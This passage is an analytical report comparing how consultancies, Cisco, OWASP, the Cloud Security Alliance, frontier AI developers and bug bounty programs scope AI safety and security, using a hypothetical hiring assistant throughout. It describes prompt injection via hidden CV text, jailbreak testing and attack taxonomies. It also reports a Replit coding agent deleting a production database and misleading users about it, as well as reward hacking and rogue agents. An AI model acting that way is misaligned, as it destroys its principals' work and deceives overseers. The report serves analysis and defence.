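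KPMG does tell clients not to rely on the guide alone. It calls the list incomplete and says it should complement a company's existing rules on security, privacy and suppliers. A client that followed this advice would keep its specialist procedures and use the ten pillars to see what AI adds to them.

### Gartner's trust, risk and security management

Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives, uses the term AI TRiSM, short for AI trust, risk and security management. According to Gartner's *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models*, AI TRiSM "ensures AI governance, trustworthiness, fairness, reliability, robustness, efficacy and data protection". The list of techniques that follows includes data protection, monitoring, application security and "adversarial attack resistance", but nothing specifically for fairness.

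The definition has changed over time. *What It Takes to Make AI Safe and Effective*, an earlier article by the Gartner analyst Litan, describes a framework that "supports" a similar list of qualities, ending with privacy. In the later version that Gomstyn and Jonker quote in IBM's *What is AI TRiSM?*, the framework "ensures" the qualities, which is a much larger promise, and data protection has replaced privacy. The change from privacy to data protection may be smaller than it looks, but Gartner's steps for protecting data are about classifying it and controlling access to it, so an assistant that guesses at an applicant's illness would satisfy them.

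The two primary risks Gartner identifies are exposure of sensitive data and inaccurate, illegal or otherwise unwanted results that lead to "bad outcomes for enterprise users". Discrimination by the hiring assistant might count as an illegal result, but the enterprise user is the recruiter, not the applicant who is harmed.

The recommended program has five steps. A company assigns accountability and sets policies, finds all its AI applications, improves its control of data, installs AI TRiSM technology, and then keeps monitoring and testing. The fourth step is a little circular, since it amounts to managing trust, risk and security by installing technology to manage them. Part of that technology inspects AI interactions as they happen, which might well stop a message containing another applicant's salary. Unequal selection rates would not show up in any single interaction, so someone would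 have to compute them separately from many decisions. Gartner's page does not say who would do this.

| Guidance | Adversary | Fairness measure | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM on AI safety | Hackers and "bad actors" | None; mentions "algorithmic fairness assessments" | Developers, technology companies, governments and nonprofits |
| The Atlas, in Bagehorn and colleagues | Varies by risk; for poisoning, an outsider or insider | None in the definition of decision bias | Left to the organization |
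| The ten pillars, in KPMG | "Bad actors" | None | A council guides KPMG's own practice |
| The control guide, in KPMG | Attackers, without stated goals or access | Assessments against the client's own tolerance | The client assigns roles in a matrix |
| AI TRiSM, in Gartner | Implied by "adversarial attack resistance" | None | Users and providers share responsibility |

### One label, several buyers

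This material is openly commercial. IBM's articles on safety and alignment end with links to its consultants and to watsonx.governance, its software for managing AI risk. Gartner's page has a form for the reader's contact details. EY's *Know Your AI* (2023), the page for a service on AI accountability, promises that clients can "move faster and scale responsibly". KPMG's guide ends with offers to tailor the controls, help put them in place, and test and report on them. KPMG warns that it may not be allowed to provide some of its services to companies whose accounts it audits.

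A broad label suits this business because the problems have different buyers. A service that protects against prompt injection would mainly interest the head of security, and an audit of selection rates would interest human resources and lawyers. In a leaflet for its AI Trust services, KPMG (2026) lists nearly all of these buyers: finance, human resources, technology executives, security and privacy officers, and the risk, compliance, legal and internal audit teams. ITWeb's *Building trust in AI*, which comes from KPMG's press office, offers the ten pillars to heads of information, risk and audit. The label also helps sell software. In a leaflet with the software firm OneTrust, KPMG describes an intake process that evaluates each model across all ten pillars.

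The firms give their own reason for a single program. IBM's *Gartner® Market Guide for AI TRiSM*, a page promoting Gartner's research alongside IBM's products, argues that "siloed teams" look at different aspects of AI and need a framework to bring them together. The argument is sensible, even though IBM has something to sell. If rewarding a hiring assistant for speed causes unequal selection rates, the person who notices probably works for the employer and the person who can change the reward works for the vendor, so they need a way to find each other. A shared inventory also helps, because a security team can't test a hiring assistant it doesn't know about.

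But teams can work in the same program and still define the problem differently. On that page, IBM offers two products together, Guardium AI Security and watsonx.governance, which work from a common inventory. It still distinguishes AI security teams from AI risk teams, and each has its own job.

The firms offer little evidence of results. Bagehorn and colleagues report that many IBM customers have used the Atlas to think about their risks, which is evidence of demand. Litan claims that organizations with rigorous AI TRiSM "move more valuable AI models into production". Even if that is true, companies that manage risk carefully may also be better at running AI projects in general. Having more models in production also doesn't mean fewer leaked salaries or fairer selection. Surveys of what companies spend on and mitigate are a better place to look for such effects.

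## Cisco's combined security and safety framework

The firms in the previous section put security and fairness under one label largely because their clients have to deal with both. Cisco, a network company that also sells security software, gave a more technical reason for joining security to safety, which is that attackers combine the two. Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025) reported the framework's launch on December 16, 2025. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) set it out in full and described it as a way to classify "the full range of AI risks".

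### Two definitions and a list of attacks

Chang and colleagues define AI security as protection against "unauthorized use, availability attacks, and integrity compromise" throughout a system's life, together with "ensuring AI accountability". Including accountability is unusual, since most companies list it as a principle of responsible AI. They argue that people must be able to see, audit and control what AI agents do because the agents increasingly act with people's own permissions.

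The same report defines AI safety as helping ensure that AI systems behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values". This covers most of what other companies call responsible or trustworthy AI. Safety is usually distinguished from security by whether the harm comes from an accident or an attack, but this definition describes good behavior without specifying why a system might fall short of it. If an attacker tricks a chatbot into insulting customers, the chatbot has failed on both security and safety. Because the definitions overlap this much, it is reasonable to want a merged framework.

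Chang and colleagues and Cisco's launch post, *The New Baseline for AI Security*, also call the whole scheme the "AI Security Framework", which describes its contents better than the longer name does.

The framework's main part is a hierarchy of attacks. The top level lists 19 objectives, or attackers' goals, such as stealing a model. The next two levels list 40 techniques for reaching those goals and 112 variants, called subtechniques. A fourth level, the exact procedures, changes too fast to catalog. The CV with white text would fall under the objective "goal hijacking", the technique "indirect prompt injection" and the subtechnique "instruction manipulation". A tester who looked up that subtechnique would find two neighboring variants, disguised instructions and instructions that involve several agents, and could try those too. This gives the tester more help than KPMG's advice to hold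 a red team exercise.

The other part is a list of 25 types of harmful content in five groups:

- cybersecurity and hacking (2 types)
- safety harms and toxicity (16 types, from profanity to weapons)
- integrity compromise (4 types: false statements and unauthorized financial, legal or medical advice)
- intellectual property (2 types)
- privacy (1 type)

Chang and colleagues introduce the 25 kinds of content as a separate list and note that such output is "not necessarily the result of adversarial attacks". But in the full taxonomy at the end of their report, all 25 appear as subtechniques under an attacker's objective and are included in the total of 112, so more than a fifth of the attack variants are kinds of content. This matters because Chang and colleagues want companies to use the categories for reporting incidents. A company that did so would record a chatbot's mistake about tax law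 under an attacker's objective, even if there had been no attack.

The numbering also differs between the body of the report and the full taxonomy. In the body, objective 5 is "System Manipulation", which Chang and colleagues connect to the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's AI Act. In the taxonomy, it is "Persistence", meaning an attacker's ability to keep a foothold in a system. Objective 2 is data theft in one and jailbreaking in the other. Cisco can correct such slips in the updated version it keeps online, but two companies that exchanged codes from the report could easily misunderstand each other.

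### Unfair decisions and wrong goals

The definition of safety is much broader than the entries that follow it:

| Word in the definition | Closest entries | What has no entry |
|---|---|---|
| Ethically | Most of the content types, such as scams and child exploitation | Unethical decisions that involve no harmful text |
| Reliably | False statements; unauthorized professional advice | Ordinary errors in scoring or ranking |
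| Fairly | Hate speech and harassment; tampering that biases a model | Unequal treatment or selection rates |
| Transparently | None | Decisions that nobody can explain |
| In alignment with human values | Goal hijacking and goal manipulation | An agent that pursues the wrong goal with no attacker present |

The framework includes bias among the threats, but as the result of tampering. One subtechnique of data poisoning is "reinforcement biasing", where "biasing" need not mean discrimination. The part on supply chains covers intentional changes to training data or to the model that "create bias", and a later passage mentions "adversarial manipulation that could lead to biased outputs". If a security team used these entries to investigate why the hiring assistant selects 30% of one group and 21% of another, it would look for poisoned records and find none. It might then end the investigation,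 although the assistant was still marking people down for gaps in their work history.

Chang and colleagues treat goals similarly, writing about adversaries who subvert AI systems "by corrupting their goals rather than their code", and about an attacker who "coerces misalignment". Even the entry called "rogue agent introduction" belongs to "agent injection", a technique in which somebody slips a hostile agent into a system. But the hiring assistant that favors people who can start on Monday learned that preference from the vendor's own reward, with no attacker involved.

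These gaps follow from the way Cisco built the taxonomy. The online version of Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* is "organized by attacker objective and attack technique", so every entry needs someone who wants the harm to happen. Content types can be made to fit, since an attacker might want any of them, but a selection criterion that disadvantages one group by accident doesn't fit because nobody intends the harm. Cisco could reply that the framework is for security teams and that others will look after fairness. That would be a sensible division of labor, but it isn't compatible with covering the full range of AI risks, and a manager who took that phrase literally would have no reason to commission a separate fairness audit.

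The framework does better on privacy. "LLM data leakage" would cover the salary that the hiring assistant revealed. The privacy content type also includes a system's ability to "extract, infer, or expose" private information, so it covers the guess about an applicant's illness, which many security checklists would miss. The content list applies to user inputs as well as model outputs, so a filter based on it might even block the recruiter's question about which applicants are likely to become pregnant.

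### Attacks that end in harmful content

Cisco's case for combining security and safety is strongest where it concerns content. Chang and colleagues argue that attackers often break through a model's defenses to obtain hate speech, malware or disinformation. In one example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get past content filters while also stealing training data. A security team won't learn what the model produces after its defenses fail if it checks only whether they fail, and a content team that asks the model plain questions won't learn what a persistent user could extract. Chang and colleagues give examples but no estimate of how often attackers work this way, though the point about testing holds even if such attacks are uncommon.

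They propose checking whether each jailbreak method can produce each type of content. The taxonomy has five jailbreak variants and 25 content types, which makes 125 combinations. This would improve on a single pass rate. If one method produced every type of content, the developer would have a general vulnerability to fix. If several methods produced medical advice and nothing else, the weakness would lie in what the model had learned to refuse.

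Each cell in the grid needs many attempts. After 20 failed attacks in one cell, a true success rate of nearly 14% would still be consistent with the result at the 95% confidence level, and an attacker may try far more than 20 times. The grid also needs a row for ordinary questions with no attack, because better jailbreak defenses would fix a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice only under attack, but not one that gives it to anyone who asks.

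Most of the grid is irrelevant to the hiring assistant. The assistant harms people through a ranking, which contains no hate speech for a filter to find, and jailbreaking it would not reveal the selection rates. The argument therefore supports combining security with content safety, which is one part of safety as Cisco defines it, but not with fairness or the choice of goals.

Cisco's later paper, *The Domains and Organizational Functions of AI Security*, builds on the first framework with a higher-level scheme that divides AI security into five domains. It invites companies to adapt the scheme while "preserving the core distinctions between domains". This is good advice, and following it would have improved the first framework. That framework may become harder to change as others build on it. Chang, Anderson and colleagues announced that AIUC-1, a standard for companies adopting AI, will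 put the framework into practice.

### Cisco's comparison table

Chang and colleagues justify Cisco's new framework partly with a table that scores it and existing ones on seven dimensions: content safety, AI security, coverage of the whole lifecycle, agents and tools, media other than text, the supply chain, and "unified integration". Cisco's framework gets a "yes" on all seven. The other four columns cover MITRE ATLAS (a catalog of attacks on AI systems from the research organization MITRE), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, OWASP's lists, and the guidelines of several AI companies taken together. These four columns get three "yes" scores in total, out of a possible 28.

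This result depends a lot on the choice of rows and columns. No row covers fairness or alignment, even though Cisco's definition of safety includes both. If the table had a fairness row, Cisco's framework would probably not earn a "yes". The NIST column covers only the attack taxonomy, and there is no column for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge deals with fairness. The last row, "unified integration", more or less tests whether a framework does what Cisco set out to do. Chang and colleagues also don't define the difference between "partial" and "yes".

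OWASP's scores are the easiest to check. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit that publishes lists of the ten most important security risks for various kinds of software, including one list for applications built on large language models and another for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the agent list a week before Cisco's launch. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the current order of the language model list.

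| | Language model applications (August 2026) | Agents (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain | Supply chain |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure communication between agents |
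| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Exploitation of human trust in agents |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Cisco gave OWASP a "no" on content safety. That was already wrong in December 2025, because the 2025 edition of OWASP's language model list had an entry on misinformation, which is one of Cisco's own 25 content types. In an appendix to its report, Cisco credits OWASP with "limited content safety coverage", which sounds like a "partial". Cisco also gave OWASP a "no" on media other than text, which is now out of date. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by a security vendor, the prompt injection entry covers attacks that cross between media.

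The "partial" scores for agents and the supply chain are harsh, given that OWASP has a whole list for agents and a supply chain entry on both lists. But they are defensible as judgments about detail, since Cisco names 22 supply chain threats and each OWASP list has only ten risks in total.

Cisco describes itself as a co-developer of the NIST, MITRE and OWASP work, and its researcher Hyrum Anderson sat on the expert review board for the agent list. But the report's references date the OWASP lists to 2023 and 2024, so some of the scores may be based on old editions.

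### Misinformation and rogue agents at OWASP

OWASP promises only security, yet it also covers some failures that involve no attacker. Its *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* calls false but credible output a "core vulnerability" and gives two scenarios. In one, attackers notice that coding assistants keep recommending software packages that don't exist, and publish malicious packages under those names. In the other, a company launches an insufficiently accurate medical chatbot, patients are harmed and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP notes that this "did not require a malicious attacker", although it lists the scenario under "Example Attack Scenarios". The first scenario is a good argument for having security teams work on accuracy, because the attackers exploited an error they hadn't caused.

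The entry mentions bias in training data only as a cause of false statements. It would cover an assistant that invented a criminal record for applicants from one group, but not one that read every CV correctly and still selected one group at 70% of the other's rate.

In August 2026 misinformation rose from ninth to seventh in OWASP's ranking of LLM risks. OWASP (2026) had for the first time tested its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents, and the two disagreed in places. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that misinformation was among the leading risks by number of incidents, while prompt injection, which the experts put first, would have missed the top ten. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but the count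 would also be low if the experts overrated the problem. Public records are also skewed, because a lawyer who cites an invented case gets into the news and a company that quietly blocks an attack does not. Still, security specialists might be expected to rank attacks above accidents, as they did here.

The agent list goes further by including rogue agents as its tenth entry, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe in terms of "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Their example is an AI coding agent on the software platform Replit. According to Sotiropoulos (2026) in *Agentic Security*, the agent invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it, all without having been attacked. His slides define rogue agents as "misaligned or compromised" on one page and as "compromised or malicious" in a summary from a draft of the list,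 so OWASP's wording was inconsistent about whether an attacker was necessary. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* uses the broader definition, referring to agents "drifting or being compromised".

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, another vendor's summary, defines a rogue agent by how it acts, whatever the cause. The summary includes "reward hacking", in which an agent games the measure it has been given. This is close to the hiring assistant's preference for quick acceptance. OWASP, a security organization, therefore has an entry that covers a wrong goal without an attacker, which Cisco's security and safety framework lacks.

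OWASP's remedies are still those of a security team. Sotiropoulos recommends limiting what agents can reach, watching them for changes in behavior and treating anomalies "like insider threats". Taking away an agent's power to delete a database protects equally well against an attacker and the agent's own mistakes, which is probably the most practical reason to handle the two together. But the hiring assistant has to rank people to be useful, so nobody can take that power away. Monitoring wouldn't detect a change in its behavior either, because it has favored quick acceptance since it was installed.

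### The Cloud Security Alliance's controls

The Cloud Security Alliance, which sets security standards for cloud computing, also addressed both security and safety, but under the name "safety". In December 2023 it launched an "AI Safety Initiative" with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Cloud Security Alliance, 2023). Three months later Ken Huang, co-chair of two of its working groups, explained in *AI Safety vs. AI Security: Navigating the Commonality and Differences* (2024) that the initiative would focus on security at first and cover safety in the long term.

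Huang tied security to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and put alignment and bias, including bias in recruitment, under safety. He also observed that security had well-established terms, while safety lacked common definitions. This probably explains why the initiative started with security, since an organization of security specialists could begin writing security controls at once. For a while, though, anyone going by the initiative's name would have expected work on bias and alignment that was still to come.

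The Cloud Security Alliance's main product for companies is the AI Controls Matrix, a list of measures that an auditor can check. Its *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* uses "trustworthy AI" as an umbrella term for resistance to attacks, privacy, fairness and several other qualities. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that version 1.1 has 247 control objectives in 18 "security domains".

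Those domains cover more than security. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, a listing of an earlier version, includes a control called "Bias and Fairness Assessment". The listing groups it with the governance controls, alongside an ethics committee and an explainability requirement, and puts "Data Poisoning Prevention & Detection" with the data controls. A company using the matrix can therefore investigate unequal selection rates without first suspecting sabotage, whereas Cisco's taxonomy gives it no way to do so.

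The matrix is also clearer about who should act. Cisco addresses "organizations" in general and doesn't divide the work between those that build a system and those that buy it. The Cloud Security Alliance has separate guidelines for auditing customers, *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)*, which make the customer responsible for controls on "security, privacy, and compliance risks" in its own organization. Fairness isn't named there, so an employer would have to recognize that discrimination law makes selection rates a compliance matter, and then assign someone who knows how to compute them.

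## Frontier developers' safety frameworks

Cisco counts fairness, reliability and ethics as parts of AI safety. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, use the term much more narrowly in their frontier safety frameworks. These policies cover biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control, and most do not address how a system treats job applicants.

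METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Its overview *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which predates the current versions, counts twelve. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked on the proposal, a company would declare it unsafe to train a model with certain capabilities without certain protections, which would give the company a strong reason to have those protections ready in time.

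### From threshold to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows this plan closely. It defines severe harm as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical, and OpenAI runs evaluations to see whether a model has reached them. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them even during development, which must halt until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

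In August 2026 OpenAI found that an upcoming model, Astra, might warrant a Critical rating for cybersecurity. Another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models for two weeks. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold and left many Astra workloads paused until they could meet stricter security rules. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the model's rating, the first Critical rating the company had given.

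The threshold therefore led to expensive action, which an instruction like "ensure robustness" usually does not. But some work on Astra continued, and the halt in the framework lasts only until OpenAI specifies safeguards that it considers adequate. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, so different rules may apply to the next model.

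Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit catastrophic sabotage, and one concerns AI that can automate research. For each, Anthropic lists its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry, but says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, in the first version, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

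Anthropic's policy still includes some firmer promises. The company will delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The policy leaves the company free to pause in other cases too. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

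The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also ties protections to capability levels and covers only "severe risks". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the latest version an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

### Thieves, users and the model itself

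These policies use security, misuse safeguards and alignment to address different risks. Security mainly means protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's restrictions. Misuse safeguards, such as filters and access controls, stop users from getting dangerous help. Alignment is meant to prevent the model itself from acting against its developer. OpenAI defines it as making AI systems "behave as intended and responsive to human oversight", where "as intended" presumably means as OpenAI intends.

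OpenAI doesn't apply all three everywhere. At the High threshold, its framework lists these safeguards:

| Capability | Security controls | Misuse safeguards | Misalignment safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external release | For large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |

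The cybersecurity row has the most entries because a model that hacks well could help criminals and also break through the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to control it. The last row has surprisingly few entries, given that OpenAI's stated concern about self-improvement includes maintaining human control of AI. OpenAI partly fills this gap elsewhere in the framework, which calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model with High capabilities can also carry out a long attack without human direction.

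Anthropic's record of changes shows how much its security requirements depend on the threat model. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to cover sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons threat at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak that worked on every question was more likely to lead to this than theft by an employee. The corresponding threat from automated research was sabotage by the AI, which doesn't require theft. The argument is specific enough for a security engineer to dispute, but the change also made the standard easier for Anthropic to meet. The current recommendations for AI that can automate research cover insiders again and call for controls on everyone up to the chief executive.

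As models become more capable, security also comes to mean protection against the company's own model. In August 2026 OpenAI described security measures as ones that "limit what AI systems can access or affect". Anthropic plans to search its development logs for worrying behavior by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves". The same barriers can protect against a thief and a misaligned model, much as OWASP's limits on agents protect against both attackers and mistakes. The tests still differ, because testing the barriers against outside attackers doesn't show whether the model would try to get past them.

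OpenAI's alignment research covers reward hacking, the kind of fault that makes the hiring assistant prefer people who can start on Monday. The research might well produce methods that help the vendor. But a bad ranking of CVs is far below any threshold in these frameworks, so none of them would require anyone to use those methods on the assistant.

### Where fairness and privacy went

None of Anthropic's four thresholds concerns discrimination or personal data. Anthropic writes that it also considers non-catastrophic risks important, and that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts "address other concerns". OpenAI says in a footnote that its other safety measures deal with many less severe harms. Google DeepMind says its framework complements Google's other responsibility practices and AI Principles. Google (2026) manages everyday harms through content safety policies and a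 Prohibited Use Policy, and lists child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information among the main areas.

Moving a harm to a usage policy also shifts responsibility for it, mainly to the customer, whose conduct the policy restricts. The policy could forbid a recruiter from asking which applicants are likely to become pregnant, but it would do little about the unequal selection rates, which are unintended and violate no instruction. A content policy wouldn't catch them either.

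OpenAI's criteria help explain why discrimination isn't one of its tracked risks. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Discrimination in hiring is plausible, and an employer can measure it. Whether it is severe in OpenAI's sense depends on how many employers use the same model. It fits the last two criteria least well, because employers discriminated long before AI and a court can order compensation. But OpenAI counts an old harm as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale or cost, and one model that screened applicants for thousands of employers might make discrimination possible at a new scale.

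### NVIDIA and Cohere

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, identifies two developers whose frontier frameworks do cover discrimination. NVIDIA, a chip company that also releases AI models, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale". Silva says an independent AI ethics committee must review such a risk. Cohere, which sells models mainly to businesses, includes "harm in ordinary, non-malicious use" and counts discriminatory outcomes among these harms.

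The two phrases would work differently for the hiring assistant. Under NVIDIA's, somebody would have to decide whether the gap was unlawful and whether one employer's applicants amount to "scale". The legal question depends on whether the job requires an unbroken work history, and it is becoming harder to answer in the United States as federal agencies withdraw their guidance. A review doesn't guarantee a fix, but it assigns a particular group of people to look at the problem.

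Under Cohere's phrase, a harm need not be illegal, large-scale or caused by an attacker. Cisco's taxonomy left out unequal selection rates because it assumed that harm needs an attacker. Cohere's phrase could even cover the preference for quick acceptance. But its breadth makes it harder to enforce, because nearly every fault in a business product is a harm in ordinary use. Silva's description of the two provisions includes no selection ratio or other number that would trigger action.

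### The dispute over scope

Silva's main objection is that most frontier frameworks have no trigger for a model that works worse for some racial groups, or that disadvantages Black people in housing, employment or criminal justice. A developer that discovered such a problem could therefore follow its framework perfectly and do nothing. Silva also rejects the premise that racism is less than catastrophic, and argues that the narrow scope spreads, because frameworks determine which evaluations developers build and evaluations influence which research gets funded. (Silva tests that last claim by counting conference papers.)

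The developers defend the scope of their frameworks as a way to focus attention on the most serious risks. OpenAI wants the most severe risks to receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude", and Anthropic prefers to focus its policy on its central measures against catastrophe rather than cover every obligation it has. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the previous version of Google DeepMind's framework was meant to separate routine concerns from the most consequential threats so that the right procedures start at the right time. A committee that has to decide within days whether to halt a training run probably shouldn't have to review selection rates at the same time.

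Discrimination is also technically hard to fit to a capability threshold, which suits a danger that grows as models improve and that a developer can test for before release. A weak model may discriminate more than a strong one, and nobody can compute a hiring assistant's selection rates without the employer's applicants. This is a good argument against a capability threshold for fairness, but a weaker one against any trigger at all. Before release, a developer could score thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and promise to investigate if the average gap in scores exceeded a stated limit.

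Defenders can also point out that other rules, such as employment law, cover discrimination whether or not OpenAI has a threshold for it. But employment law mostly gives the duty to the employer, who can't retrain the model. The defense also depends on how strong those other rules are, which was the weakness of Peter Kyle's case for dropping bias from the UK institute's work.

OpenAI has already had a similar argument about persuasion. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many aspects of the problem need a response from society, but denied that this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. The same objection applies to a developer that leaves discrimination entirely to the courts.

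Manipulation has since returned in another document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has risk tiers for cyber offense, weapons, loss of control and "harmful manipulation", but none for discrimination. OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union, so the law may well be why manipulation came back.

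The critics are right that developers should have a duty on fairness, but it need not be in the same document as the rules on bioweapons. A separate fairness policy would answer most of Silva's objection if it had a test, a limit and a named owner rather than just a general principle, and it would not distract the people who watch for catastrophes. Including fairness in a frontier framework would also achieve less than Silva assumes, since Anthropic's strictest measures are now recommendations.

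### What "safe" tells a business customer

Suppose the hiring assistant's vendor tells the employer that the underlying model is safe, and cites the model developer's frontier framework. The employer can infer that the developer looked for a few severe dangers and decided either that the model wasn't capable enough to pose them or that the safeguards were sufficient. That doesn't mean the risk is low. Anthropic's reports, for example, weigh a model's risks against its benefits, and the company has promised to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risks in absolute terms.

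The employer also learns almost nothing from the developer's framework about the assistant's four failures. Developers test whether a jailbreak can get a model to help with weapons, not whether a line of white text can move one applicant up a list. The salary leaked because of the access the vendor gave the assistant. The vendor added the reward for speed after the developer had finished training the model, so even an excellent assessment of the original model's alignment would have missed it.

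Marketing makes it easier to mistake a safety framework for a promise of fairness. Google DeepMind's web page *Frontier Safety* describes the company's framework as protocols that ensure its models "remain reliable, thoroughly tested, and aligned with human values". A buyer could reasonably take that to include fair treatment, although the framework addresses only severe risks. Bad news from a developer is just as easy to misread. An employer can't tell from Anthropic's pause on new models whether the Claude model it already uses ranks applicants fairly. To find out, it would still have to compare selection rates across groups of applicants.

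## What companies accept as an AI vulnerability report

Frontier frameworks rely mostly on developers' own tests, but outsiders also find flaws. When an outsider reports one, the company has to decide whether it is a security flaw. That decision determines which team reads the report, how urgently the company acts and whether the reporter gets paid.

### Disclosure policies and severity scores

In a vulnerability disclosure policy, a company states which products outsiders may test, which flaws it accepts and how to report them. Some policies include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A bug bounty program also pays researchers, usually more for more severe flaws. Staff try to reproduce the reported flaw, rate its severity and pass it to engineers who can fix it. According to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, thousands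 of organizations run disclosure or bounty programs.

Many companies rate a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) gives an example that fits CVSS well. An attacker uses prompt injection to make a customer service chatbot look up an order without authorization and return another customer's details, which is a clear breach of confidentiality.

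A flaw that affects none of the three properties scores zero, however easy it is to trigger. A chatbot that writes hateful text on request would therefore score zero. The hiring assistant's unequal selection rates would too, because although the rankings may be unjust, nobody has tampered with them. The latest version of CVSS includes a "Safety" metric, but Barlow explains that it concerns human injury from an exploited technical flaw.

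Barlow also points out that harm depends on the setting: hateful text in an advertisement for a children's book is worse than the same text on an internal page. She recommends that each company write its own severity table around its worst-case outcomes. Barlow works for Intigriti, which runs bounty programs and designs such tables for clients, so her advice partly promotes its services. A table like this may also underrate harm to people who aren't the company's customers. An employer whose worst case is damage to its brand, for example, may give little weight to harm to rejected applicants.

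### Microsoft's ratings and its content list

Microsoft's approach goes back to a taxonomy that covered both attacks and accidents. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) listed eleven intentional failures, such as poisoned training data and stolen models, and tied them to confidentiality, integrity and availability. In seven of them, the attacker breaks no traditional access rule and uses the system much as anyone else would. The paper also listed six unintended failures, including reward hacking, which describes the hiring assistant's preference for quick acceptance, but neither list had an entry for bias.

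Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) adapted the taxonomy into a guide for rating reports about machine learning, but kept only the intentional failures. They limited the guide to malicious behavior that would lead to a security incident or a fix. That limit was reasonable for a security team, but it excluded reports of reward hacking.

Microsoft now has a classification for AI systems with two categories of security vulnerability. Inference manipulation means changing a model's response to an individual request. Inferential information disclosure means working out secrets by questioning the model. The main ratings, which assume that any data or model involved is confidential, are as follows:

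| Vulnerability | What the attacker achieves | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, or input perturbation (altering a valid input so that the model errs) | Takes another user's data or acts with that user's privileges | Critical if the victim does nothing; Important if the victim has to click |
| Model theft | Works out a model's design or weights | Critical |
| Training data reconstruction | Recovers individual training records | Important |
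| Attribute inference | Learns sensitive facts about a training record | Important |
| Input extraction | Recovers what another user typed | Important |
| Membership inference | Learns whether a record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Property inference | Learns sensitive facts about the training data as a whole | Moderate |

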